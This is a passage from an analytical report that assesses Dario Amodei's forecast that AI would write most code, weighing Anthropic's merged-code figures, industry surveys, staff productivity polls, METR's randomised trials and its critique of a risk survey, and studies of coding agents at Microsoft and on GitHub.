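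This corrects a real misunderstanding, and the March 2025 transcript supports him. His defence of the forecast itself is weaker. He said that it had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many users of its models, but the original forecast was not limited to some places. With that limit, one team that uses AI heavily would be enough to make it true. Among the customers, Spotify's figure of 73% of pull requests, which Anthropic's *Q&A* repeats, is high but below 90% even by that generous measure.

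Amodei also told Patel that he had made the forecast "about eight or nine months ago", but he had made it eleven months earlier. If he had made it in May or June 2025, the six months would have ended in November or December, when Opus 4.5 was already out and the forecast was closer to the truth. The mistake is easy to make in conversation, but it makes his forecast look more accurate than it was.

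Anthropic came closest to a formal answer in a June 2026 footnote, which separated its leaders' broader estimates from the share of merged lines. Redwood had drawn the same distinction eight months earlier and asked the company to publish an official number and explain what it covered. Anthropic did so when it published the measured share for May. It did not say whether Amodei had been using the broader definition at Dreamforce, and it did not revisit the forecast.

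### Anthropic's merged code

The share of merged code written by AI almost certainly did not reach 90% by Amodei's deadline. In the month of the deadline, he gave a range that started at 70%, and Redwood's estimate a month later was far lower.

Amodei's forecast came true late, and the date depends on whether auto-generated files are counted. Claude's share of all merged lines was above 80% in May 2026. By November, Anthropic's securities filing put Claude's share of new code at over 90%. If that figure also refers to merged lines, the company probably passed 90% between those dates, 14 to 20 months after the forecast. But if a tenth of merged lines were auto-generated, 81% of the total would amount to 90% of the rest. With those files excluded, Anthropic may therefore have reached 90% by the spring of 2026, around the end of the period Redwood expected and more than half a year after the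 deadline.

The twelve-month part is harder to judge. Six days before the twelve months ended, Cherny put the company's average at about 80%. "Essentially all" would be true only if nearly all of the remaining fifth was auto-generated or wrongly attributed, which is possible but unlikely. Krieger's statement a month earlier suggests that "essentially all" was true of most products. Amodei said only that it "may" happen, so these figures do not prove him wrong, and it was a good forecast of how Anthropic's most advanced teams would be working a year later.

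### All useful code at Anthropic

The forecast looks more accurate if scripts and experiments are counted. In October 2025 Redwood thought Claude's share of all useful code was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, so above 70%. The range Amodei gave in September is consistent with this. At the six-month deadline the share was probably somewhat below 90%, though possibly above. By spring 2026 Anthropic's leaders put it at 90% or more. On this definition, the forecast most likely came true between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, at most several months late.

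Nobody has published a count, and making one would be difficult because someone would have to decide which scripts had been useful. The definition is also the easiest to satisfy. Suppose an engineer still types 100 lines a day and now also has Claude write 900 lines of scripts for charts that previously seemed not worth making. Claude's share is 90%, although it has not replaced any of the engineer's typing.

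The same uncertainty applies to "essentially all" in March 2026. If Claude wrote 95% of useful code by then, people would disagree about whether that was "essentially all". The available estimates are also too rough to distinguish 90% from 95%.

### Software worldwide

The forecast is most naturally read as being about all software, and on that reading it failed by a wide margin. In early September 2025, about a week before the six months were up, The Information published a column on why the prediction had not worked out. Its reporters asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. The answer cited surveys suggesting that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, though a chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence. Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of the startup Julius AI, told the reporters he could believe that AI was writing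 or drafting 90% of front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see, but he thought the share was much lower for the code running behind it.

DX, a company that measures the work of software teams, has better numbers, which it gets by asking developers how much of their merged code AI wrote. Its report on more than 135,000 developers at 425 organisations put the share at 22% in the last quarter of 2025, just after the six-month deadline. The share was 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, which included the twelve-month deadline, and DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* described it as hardly changing.

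DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reported that the average share of AI-authored code then jumped to 51.9% in the second quarter, across more than 400 companies. This is the best recent estimate for the industry outside the leading AI companies, but it is uncertain. It averages developers' own guesses within each company. Some developers may exaggerate because they think their managers reward AI use, while others may overlook code that agents wrote without supervision. DX interprets the answers as the share of coding work that people hand to AI and warns against reading them as a literal count of code, though it has elsewhere described more than half of merged code as AI-authored. The companies are also DX's customers, which probably pay more attention to their tools than most companies do. Some of the rise may come from changes in who answered, since the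 first-quarter survey covered more than 500 organisations.

Even from 51.9%, reaching 90% would require AI to write more than eight times as much code for each human line as it did in the spring of 2026. At 51.9%, AI writes about 1.1 lines for every line a person writes, and at 90% it writes nine.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated AI's share from the code itself rather than from developers' guesses, and their result was similar to DX's earlier surveys. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, the small named blocks from which programs are built, and applied it to more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, and less in other countries. *Science* published the paper in January 2026, so the data are older than that. The share may differ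 in other programming languages or in companies' private codebases.

Counts of openly labelled AI code are much lower. Coding agents often label the commits they help with, and AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) used these labels to measure Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub. That share rose from 0.7% in the week of 29 September 2025 to 4.5% in the week of 16 March 2026, just after the twelve-month deadline. All AI tools together made up roughly 5% that week. Nesbitt (2026) examined 5,682 codebases behind the open-source packages that other software depends on most, and found that developers declared AI involvement in 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026.

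These are minimum figures, because programmers can switch the signature off and code pasted from a chatbot or accepted from an autocomplete tool usually has none. The true share could be several times higher. The figures do show how quickly agents were spreading, with Nesbitt's rate rising elevenfold in eleven months.

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) judged the forecast largely true at Anthropic and wrong for code overall, giving 20% to 40% as the usual share at other businesses. The judgment about Anthropic was generous, because it relied on a single product, Cowork. That the forecast was wrong for code overall is as certain as anything in this subject, since DX's figure for the following quarter would have to be too low by a factor of four for Amodei to have been right about the whole industry in September 2025. The forecast had still not come true by mid-2026, when even Google, one of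 the heaviest users of AI among large companies, reported a share of 75%.

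## Staff surveys: how much more Anthropic's employees say they do

Claude could write nearly all of Anthropic's code without making the company's engineers much more productive. Anthropic has mostly relied on staff surveys to find out how much more work they get done. In August 2025, staff estimated that Claude made them about 50% more productive. In March 2026, the typical answer from research staff was that they produced around four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high.

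Some of the surveys report a percentage gain and others a multiple. A gain of 100% means twice as much work, or an uplift of 2. The table converts all the answers to uplift. The November and February dates are publication dates.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they got done in the same time with Claude | 1.5 on average |
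| November 2025 | 18 technical staff, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Their productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean 3.2 |
| February 2026 | 16 technical staff in a wider range of roles | Their productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2, mean about 2.5 |
| March 2026 | 130 employees from research teams | Their output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Median about 4 |

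It is tempting to read the last column as a trend, but the surveys asked different people different questions.

### The August 2025 survey

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, December 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. One in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4.5, the model that led Cherny to stop typing code, came out three months after the survey.

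The averages are less exact than they look because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands, such as 40% to 60% more work in the same time. The top band was anything over 100%, so the average depends on the number Anthropic assigned to it. Counting those answers as 200% instead of 100% would add 14 percentage points to the average.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. This was the lowest band on the form, so it includes anyone who could delegate nothing. Some people may have taken the phrase to mean no checking at all, while others allowed for a quick look. The low answers don't conflict with the much higher share of code that Amodei gave a month later, because an engineer can have Claude write a feature and still do much of the work by steering and checking it at every step.

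Anthropic saw rough confirmation of the 50% gain in its code records. When its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%. The two figures are close, but the additional pull requests may have been smaller or less important than the earlier ones.

Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. They mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. Some of the work was fixing what they called "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised code that nobody had found time to address.

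This extra work could account for about half of the reported gain. Suppose an employee used to produce 100 units of work and now produces 150. If Claude helps with 59% of the new total, it helps with about 88 units. Of those, 27%, or about 24 units, are work that nobody would have done before. People presumably skipped this work because it was less valuable. If each unit of it is worth half as much as the rest, the value of the employee's output rises by 38%, not 50%. The calculation is rough because it treats shares of work as shares of output, but it shows how a changed mix of work can inflate an estimate even when people judge their output correctly.

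For most kinds of task, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude because they had to clean up its code or figure out how it worked. Others spent the extra time testing more thoroughly or persisting with problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic could not tell what people did with the time they saved.

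### Surveys for new models

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. Several recent cards include small staff surveys. These produce estimates of productivity, but their main purpose is to help Anthropic judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The company's safety policy requires additional safeguards for a model that could.

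To test Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 employees, mostly from the 30 people who used Claude Code the most. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and took notes before estimating their productivity gain. The median estimate was 100% and the mean was 220%, so a few people must have given very high answers. Most participants said they would rather lose access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code, which suggests that the tool contributed more to their productivity than the newest model did.

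Anthropic published the next survey on 5 February 2026, two days after Krieger's remark, in the system card for Opus 4.6. It is the best evidence of what staff thought of their productivity that week. The sixteen respondents reported productivity gains from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Even if Krieger was right about the products, the typical respondent claimed to do only about twice as much work.

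The median was the same as for Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was no better. This time, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, who may benefit less than the heaviest users. No participant thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

The poll with the highest estimate followed in March and concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that staff were using before Anthropic published its system card in April. Anthropic reports in the system card for a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, that it polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

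Mythos Preview's own system card also reports an uplift of about 4 times compared with no AI, possibly from the same poll. The figure is a geometric mean, which gives very high answers less weight than an ordinary average does. Anthropic said that the answers varied widely, and it did not take them to mean that AI progress was four times as fast.

### Selected samples and unclear comparisons

One extreme answer can easily distort the mean of a small survey. If all sixteen people in the Opus 4.6 survey gave an estimate, and only one said 700%, removing that answer would lower the mean from 152% to about 115%. The median would hardly move, so it is the better number to quote.

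The August 2025 survey had a larger sample, but it may still have been unrepresentative. Anthropic received 68 responses from posts in internal chat channels and 64 from the 207 people it contacted directly. Enthusiasts and people with strong complaints probably replied more often than those with no particular opinion. The questionnaire began by asking for the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledged that this might have led employees to exaggerate the benefits of their company's product.

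The baseline some respondents used is also unclear. The Opus 4.6 system card reports the uplift "from the use of" that model, which someone could understand as a comparison with no AI or with the previous Claude model. The second comparison would produce a much lower number. "Productivity" is also ambiguous. A programmer who finishes coding tasks four times as fast, but still spends half the week in meetings and reading other people's work, does not get four times as much done. Redwood Research raised this problem in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asking what Anthropic meant by productivity uplift.

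The March poll had a better question because it specified working without AI as the comparison and covered only projects that people would have worked on regardless. That restriction should have excluded most of the extra dashboards and small repairs. But respondents had to imagine doing their current job without AI, and many of them had probably not worked that way for a year or more.

### Whether people can judge their own speed

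Even a precise question doesn't help if people don't know the answer. METR, which tests AI models, had run a trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic responded in the August study that its staff might be choosing tasks more wisely. METR had found that AI did worse in large codebases and where programmers relied on a lot of unwritten knowledge, and Anthropic's employees said they tended not to give Claude that kind of work. This is a good reason to expect a higher uplift at Anthropic than in the trial, but it isn't evidence that the employees can estimate that uplift accurately.

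METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. An early look at people's public output suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

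These respondents reported half the uplift that Anthropic's research staff did in the same month. Part of the difference may be real, because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. Also, METR asked about value, which probably rises less than output when people use AI to do things that previously weren't worth the effort. The comparison still gives some reason to doubt the estimate of 4.

Anthropic also expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than the poll's figure of 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases, and because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate such gains. It gave no corrected figure, but it finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. The poll is decent evidence that the uplift was large, but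 4 is better treated as near the top of the plausible range than as the middle.

### METR's criticisms of the Opus 4.6 survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 survey as its main evidence that the model could not automate research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. At first, eleven of the sixteen participants said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the other five, then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold.

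Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risks, objected that only eleven had been clear at first, and that groupthink or professional pressure could have influenced the result. In May, METR made more detailed criticisms in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), although it agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

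METR's most straightforward objection was to the answer options. The most sceptical was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. A participant who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have ticked the same box as one who thought there was none. That difference matters a lot in a decision about serious risks. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

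METR also doubted that people could answer accurately, given what it had learned from its trial. Participants had to judge the most that Opus 4.6 could do with better tools, after spending little time with the model. METR rated both problems as significant.

METR considered the wording a smaller problem. The survey's title and introduction told participants that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Employees could have taken this as a hint to rate the model as less capable. METR also wanted a larger sample and a description of how long each participant had used the model.

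The follow-up conversations could have pushed answers in the same direction, because Anthropic approached only people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Anthropic also had a reason to ask, since several of the five had contradicted themselves. Some, for instance, had said the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help.

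One of the five never gave a direct answer in the follow-up, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR listed this as a significant error in its original review, because fifteen participants had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR left the point out of an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

These objections are mostly that staff may have underestimated Claude, while the usual worry about productivity surveys is that staff overestimate their gains. The two errors need not cancel out, because they affect answers to different questions. When Anthropic followed up with participants, it found that nearly a third had either given a confused answer to the most important question or took their answer back on reflection. Their productivity estimates may well contain similar mistakes.

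### Asking the same question again

Biased answers can still show change if the bias stays the same. Suppose the true uplift rises from 1.5 to 3, and people always overestimate it by a third. They will say 2 in the first survey and 4 in the second, which correctly shows that uplift doubled even though both answers are too high.

Anthropic's published surveys don't quite allow this comparison. The median rose from 2 in February to about 4 in March, but the sample and the question changed along with the model. The August survey and METR's each used similar wording for different years, but respondents answered for all the years at once, so those impressed by today's models may remember the old ones as less useful than they were.

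The question about replacing a researcher came closest to being repeated. For Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance within three months. Anthropic did not follow up with participants this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers. The fairest comparison is therefore with the first answers about Opus 4.6, before any follow-up. Five of 16 participants thought that model could replace a researcher immediately or probably would within three months. Five of 18 gave comparable answers for Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. With samples this small, the question seems unable to detect even a large improvement.

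Repeating the August 2025 questionnaire would be more informative. It asked respondents to predict how much of their work they would be able to delegate a year later, so Anthropic could also check their forecasts. It recorded respondents' names, which may have made them less candid but would let Anthropic compare each person's answers over time.

Anthropic also has usage records, which cover shorter periods but don't depend on memory. It compared 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Staff were giving Claude more freedom, but the records don't measure how much more useful work the staff got done.

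### The work that staff keep

The August study is more convincing on which tasks employees delegate, because people know what they handed to Claude even if they can't say how much time it saved. In interviews with 53 respondents, engineers said they preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, separate from the rest of a project, or boring. One sent throwaway research code "straight to Claude" but personally handled difficult concepts and design problems. Another didn't use Claude for anything likely to take less than ten minutes, because explaining the task took too long.

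The work employees kept for themselves was mostly strategy, and design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing how the company worked. The survey answers were consistent with this, since design and planning showed the smallest productivity gains. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have noticed the problem.

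The work staff gave Claude was already changing. Between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code tasks, and new features from 14% to 37%. These are shares of use, so they don't show how much the total amount of such work changed, but staff were clearly using Claude for more than small repairs.

Later surveys found that some weaknesses persisted as the models improved. Users of Opus 4.5 said it was excellent at well-specified tasks but did not understand the wider goal as a human colleague would. Participants in the Opus 4.6 survey said the model struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks, weigh the organisation's priorities and find simple solutions. Staff estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview, but their colleagues still listed ambiguous week-long tasks, priorities and taste among its main weaknesses.

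## Controlled experiments on programmers using AI

In the surveys, Anthropic's staff guessed how much work they would have done without Claude. The company's code records can't be used to check those guesses, because they contain only the work that engineers did with Claude's help. An experiment can directly measure the difference AI makes. Researchers randomly choose which tasks a programmer may use AI for, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take.

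Random assignment matters because programmers normally choose when to use AI. Suppose an engineer spends one hour on each task done with Claude and three hours on each task done without it. Claude may be tripling the engineer's speed, or the engineer may be giving it the easy tasks. If a coin flip decides which tasks are done with Claude, then over many tasks both groups get a similar mix of easy and hard ones, so a large difference in time probably comes from the AI.

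Early experiments mostly found that AI helped. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed, finished 55.8% faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined trials of a similar tool at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, but even with 4,867 developers in the trials, the true effect could easily have been anywhere from 6% to 46%.

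### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

These studies had weaknesses that METR tried to avoid in its own trial. A small web server is unlike most professional work, and a count of completed tasks can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task.

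Between February and June 2025 the programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

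The developers believed their uplift was 1.25, but it was actually 0.84, so their estimate was too high by about half. If Anthropic's staff had overestimated by the same proportion in August 2025, their average estimate of 1.5 would have meant no gain. They were using newer models at a different company, so their error was probably not the same, but the trial shows that people can sincerely report a gain of this size when there isn't one.

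In the same study, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, even though AI slowed them down. Someone looking only at the amount of code would have wrongly concluded that AI had made them much more productive.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add. The projects were large and complicated, averaging over a million lines of code, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that developers relied on. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

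Some programmers instead suspected that a lack of practice caused the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* pointed out that the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was 38% faster with AI, though that person may have been unusual in other ways. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as the others, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

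The trial was well designed, but its result is limited. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been very small. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings, and said their findings were consistent with large gains from AI on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, and many now had agents such as Claude Code. A negative number in the table means AI saved time.

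| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these results don't establish that AI saved time. METR (2026) said in February that the results probably understate AI's effect, because the developers and tasks that would have benefited most were often missing from the data.

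More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Others submitted such tasks but were less likely to complete them if the coin flip ruled out AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

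Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured saving will be 10%. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. But if the developer would never have done the tenth task by hand, the 18-hour difference on that task is not a real saving.

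METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove away some people who would otherwise have tolerated working without AI, though METR thought higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who are the most like Anthropic's engineers.

METR concluded that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said more confidently that the new data suggested recent models cause "material acceleration". That claim is probably correct, but it rests more on the direction of the bias and on what developers told METR than on the measured times.

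METR is considering several new designs, each with its own problems. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but make even more of them refuse to take part. It could also give everyone the same tasks, but that would make the experiment less realistic.

Researchers at Stanford have tried the second approach on a much larger scale in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), which randomised 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company, including some who do not normally program. Programmers got no AI, Copilot with Anthropic's small Haiku model, or Copilot with stronger Claude models as well. The company removed everyone's existing AI tools beforehand, and participants spent one day in August adding features to an application whose code had never been online. Hidden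 tests graded their work. The study's registration gives the design but no results, and one day in an unfamiliar codebase will be weak evidence about engineers who know their code well.

### Studies of agents at work

When companies won't take AI away from a random group of engineers, researchers have to estimate what users would have done without it. The best recent example comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers access to Claude Code and GitHub's similar tool, Copilot CLI, around the start of 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva followed engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, using the engineers' earlier records and the output of colleagues who never used either one.

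Through the end of April, the engineers merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a likely range of 14.5% to 33.7%. They had chosen to use the tools, so they might have become more productive anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked the method by repeating the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no effect. This supports the method, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that something else changed for these engineers in January, such as a new project.

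Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, including a version that worked as an agent, so the 24% measures what the new tools added, not the difference between working with and without AI.

In a separate comparison, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. This is weak evidence that Copilot CLI is better, because the engineers were not randomly assigned to a tool and the analysis treated one day of use the same as five. The researchers also acknowledged that Microsoft owns GitHub.

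LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported a larger effect for Cursor's agent. Companies that made it their default merged 39% more pull requests, without a significant rise in the share of changes they soon had to undo. The comparison included 24 organisations that used the agent and only eight that did not.

Pull requests are only an intermediate step in producing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the whole process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions that developers publish. They compared people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active people from a year earlier who never did. Five to seven months after adopting Claude Code, the average developer's output had changed as follows:

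| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 981% |
| Commits | 199% |
| Pull requests | 146% |
| Projects worked on | 49% |
| Releases | 29% |

The increase in lines of code is larger than Anthropic's eightfold increase, which would be 700% in this table. A very large increase in code can therefore accompany a modest increase in finished software. Each release may contain more than it used to, though, so 29% could understate the gain.

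These numbers would probably be lower for busy professionals. Demirer and colleagues averaged each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 300. Across all the agents they studied, commits written by people working alongside an agent rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. People may also adopt a tool just before a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a common tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if Docker caused none of that rise, it would explain only a small part of the effect of AI.

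Some gains have faded. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. According to the summary of results for 807 projects in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), development sped up only temporarily, while the code became more complex and automated checks kept finding more problems in it. At Microsoft, the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the difference could be due to chance. Four months is too short to know whether complicated code will slow the engineers down later.

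The studies are hard to combine because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review published in November, counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, and a typical study used five of them. The review concluded that AI can help programmers, but the evidence doesn't support a single answer for every setting.

### Learning and understanding code

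An engineer who reviews Claude's code has to understand it well enough to notice mistakes. Anthropic ran a randomised trial to test whether AI interferes with this kind of understanding. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half of them could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

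The AI group scored 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people working without AI had run into and fixed more errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The results varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups were small, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning.

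Anthropic's summary of the study describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the lower scores with AI don't seem to be limited to beginners.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm, because people using them have less reason to stop and think about the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues found some support for this. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small browser game, and randomly gave each one either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines.

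Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then extended their game using only the chatbot. The agent group started with better code but did little better on this task, and did worse after adjusting for the quality of the first version. Students who copied the instructions into the agent or accepted its edits automatically tended to understand the least.

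Both trials tested people within about an hour, and neither followed them for months at work. Anthropic's engineers already know most of the languages and libraries used in the code they review, so they lose nothing by not learning them again. The results apply more directly to new hires and to code that Claude writes in areas where the reviewer has little experience. As Claude writes more of the code, fewer people will have learned how that code works by writing it.

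### Applying the results to Anthropic

METR's 19% slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in February 2026, because by then the company's engineers had Claude Opus 4.5, several versions after the models in the trial. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code whom Demirer and colleagues followed, the tool's effect on commits declined and then levelled off under the two previous Opus models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. The new model probably caused much of this rise, since these people had already had months to learn the tool.

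Anthropic's engineers also use Claude more than most of the people in these studies. At Microsoft, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the new tools on three days, and 50% more when they used them on five or more, than in weeks when they did not use them. Some of that difference may be because people use agents most in weeks when their work suits agents. Cost can limit use at other companies, but presumably matters less at Anthropic, which makes the model. METR's first participants used relatively little computing power, which may have worsened their results.

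The people who build Claude Code know its weaknesses and can fix them, though they may lose some time by using it for the sake of testing it.

Two of METR's explanations for the slowdown could apply to Anthropic, whose engineers know their own code well and rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. But the projects in METR's trial were ten years old on average, while Claude Code is a recent product that Claude has largely written. Krieger's team builds experimental products that are newer still, and Becker and colleagues thought AI could help a lot with projects of that kind. Demirer and colleagues studied public projects, which are a less certain guide to private code. Microsoft's code is private and its engineers are professionals, so the Microsoft study is probably the closest match to Anthropic.

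Timing one task at a time also fails when an engineer runs several agents at once. Suppose an engineer starts agents on three tasks that would each take 60 minutes by hand, and finishes all three after 90 minutes. The work would have taken 180 minutes by hand, so output has doubled, but if the engineer reports 90 minutes for each task, a trial like METR's will record a 50% increase in time per task. The engineer could instead report 30 minutes of attention per task, but few people can account for their attention so precisely. Participants in METR's second trial had this difficulty, and it would be worse for someone like Cherny, who merged nearly nine pull requests a day in December 2025.

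If autocomplete raised output by 26%, as in the older company trials, and the new agents added Microsoft's 24%, the combined increase would be roughly 56%. This leaves out any gain from the chatbots and agents that came in between, and it counts tasks and pull requests, which may have become smaller or less valuable. Anthropic's engineers use AI more heavily, so they could well have gained more. The twofold median uplift that its staff reported that February is plausible on this evidence, but none of these experiments comes close to confirming it.

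Anthropic does not appear to have published a randomised trial of its own engineers. It could run one without asking anybody to give up AI, by giving an unreleased model to half of its teams, chosen at random, and leaving the others on the previous model for a few weeks. That would measure only what the new model added, but repeating the trial with each release would show how quickly the gains were accumulating.

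## Models of productivity: what eight times more code can mean

No published experiment covers Anthropic's own engineers, so a few researchers have tried to calculate their uplift from the company's figures. The most useful figure is the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer. To convert that into uplift, researchers have to assume how much the extra code is worth and how much of an engineer's job is coding. Plausible assumptions give estimates from about 1.5 to 3.

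### Cheap code and valuable code

Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of the code, though people writing only a tenth of it might suggest a tenfold gain. Its reason was that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that this could be true of committed code only if its quality had fallen a long way, and that good companies hold developers responsible for what they submit. But well-written code can still have low value if what it does matters little.

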